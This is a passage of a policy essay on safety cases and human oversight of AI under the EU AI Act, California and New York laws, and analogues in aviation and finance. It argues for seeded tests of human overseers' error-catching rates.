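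Defenders of safety cases reply that independent challenge can correct this bias. Someone outside the project looks for ways to defeat each claim, and the system does not go into service until the developers have answered. An explicit argument makes this easier, because a critic can point to the step that fails. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the adviser had not done the job properly. Formal independence is not enough if the adviser lacks time or wants the next contract. An organisation could test its challengers by giving them a safety case with a few deliberately inserted serious flaws and counting how many they find.

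A safety case also becomes outdated when the system or its users change, as in the last row of the table. The hospital should therefore specify, for each claim, an event after which it will review the claim again, such as a software update, a new scanner or a failed drill.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, credit and public services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system in a safe state. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts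 on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

As Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the provider decides which oversight measures are appropriate and either builds them in or describes them in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. A company cannot escape these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make clear that human involvement does not change whether a system counts as high-risk.

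Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but it does not require such plans or set a maximum failure rate.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption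 of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. For AI in medical devices, most of these incidents are covered by the medical device reporting rules instead.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the classification rules for stand-alone uses such as hiring and public benefits by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery are postponed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the classification rules apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline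 last updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028.

### The unfinished standards

When the European Commission proposed the delay, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that technical standards and guidelines had to be ready before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Harmonised standards turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

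The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have finished only part of this work. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published, and the risk management and human oversight standards as still in development. CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the standard was approved in June 2026 but is not harmonised. National members received drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment in May.

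To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. A first standard on human oversight could therefore contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

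That standard's definition of effective oversight matters more than its date. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of compliance testing. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect errors and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it with reviewers who detect no errors. The test produces evidence of how overseers perform, but it needs specialists and its results may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running the test wherever the checklist gives an unclear result.

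Their concern about cost is reasonable for a small company, but a seeded test can be simple. If a caseworker spends five minutes on each file, 100 seeded files take a little over eight hours, spread over months of ordinary work. Preparing realistic errors would probably cost more, but a supplier could do that once for all its customers. A harder problem is that some decisions have no agreed right answer. An auditor can seed a wrong blood type, but two competent people may disagree about whether a rejected loan was fair.

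National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching human oversight requirements. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how companies should provide the human in the loop or how the requirement will be enforced. The complaint about enforcement is too strong given these fines, but until a standard defines effective oversight, an authority will find it hard to prove that a trained reviewer with a stop button doesn't meet the requirement.

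### Rules in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

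California's privacy regulations cover a wider range of companies. They regulate technology that replaces human decision-making in matters such as jobs and loans, and companies must comply from January 2027. A decision counts as human only if someone involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for knowledge and causal power. Companies do not have to measure how often this person catches errors.

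New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. The audit compares the tool's results across groups but does not test the recruiters who use it.

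Since July 2026, California has required operators of driverless vehicles to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. This rule is unusually easy to test because a city could check both requirements with a timed drill.

### Evidence that safeguards work

The strictest requirements for evidence come from outside AI law. EU aviation rules require extra training for screeners whose threat image projection (TIP) scores fall below a threshold, so the regulator relies on each screener's measured performance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year. A bank that depends on an AI system for an important function must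 include that system in the tests.

| Rule | What the organisation must have | Must it show that the safeguard works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation security | Screeners who detect projected threats | Yes, for each screener |
| DORA | Continuity plans for computer systems | Yes, through yearly tests of the plans |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | In principle, but no test or pass mark exists yet |
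| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures for the system, but no required test of a fallback |
| AI Act, Article 72 | A monitoring plan | Data on the system's performance, not specifically on its overseers |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Only after a failure |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer with knowledge and authority | No |
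| California and New York frontier laws | A published framework and incident reports | No general test of human oversight |
| New York City hiring law | An independent bias audit | For the tool's results, not for the recruiters |

Article 14 could move into the first group if the coming standard included a seeded test with a minimum catch rate and a limit on false alarms. The right minimum would differ between a hospital and a lender, so the standard might instead require each provider to set one in advance, justify it and publish the result. Aviation had an advantage because everyone agrees that a bomb in a bag is a threat. Aviation also needed years of data to establish how many projected threats give a reliable score, and no comparable record exists for most AI oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is conceptual or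 uses artificial tasks in controlled studies. Companies that begin seeded tests before December 2027 could supply some of the missing data if they publish their poor results as well as their good ones.
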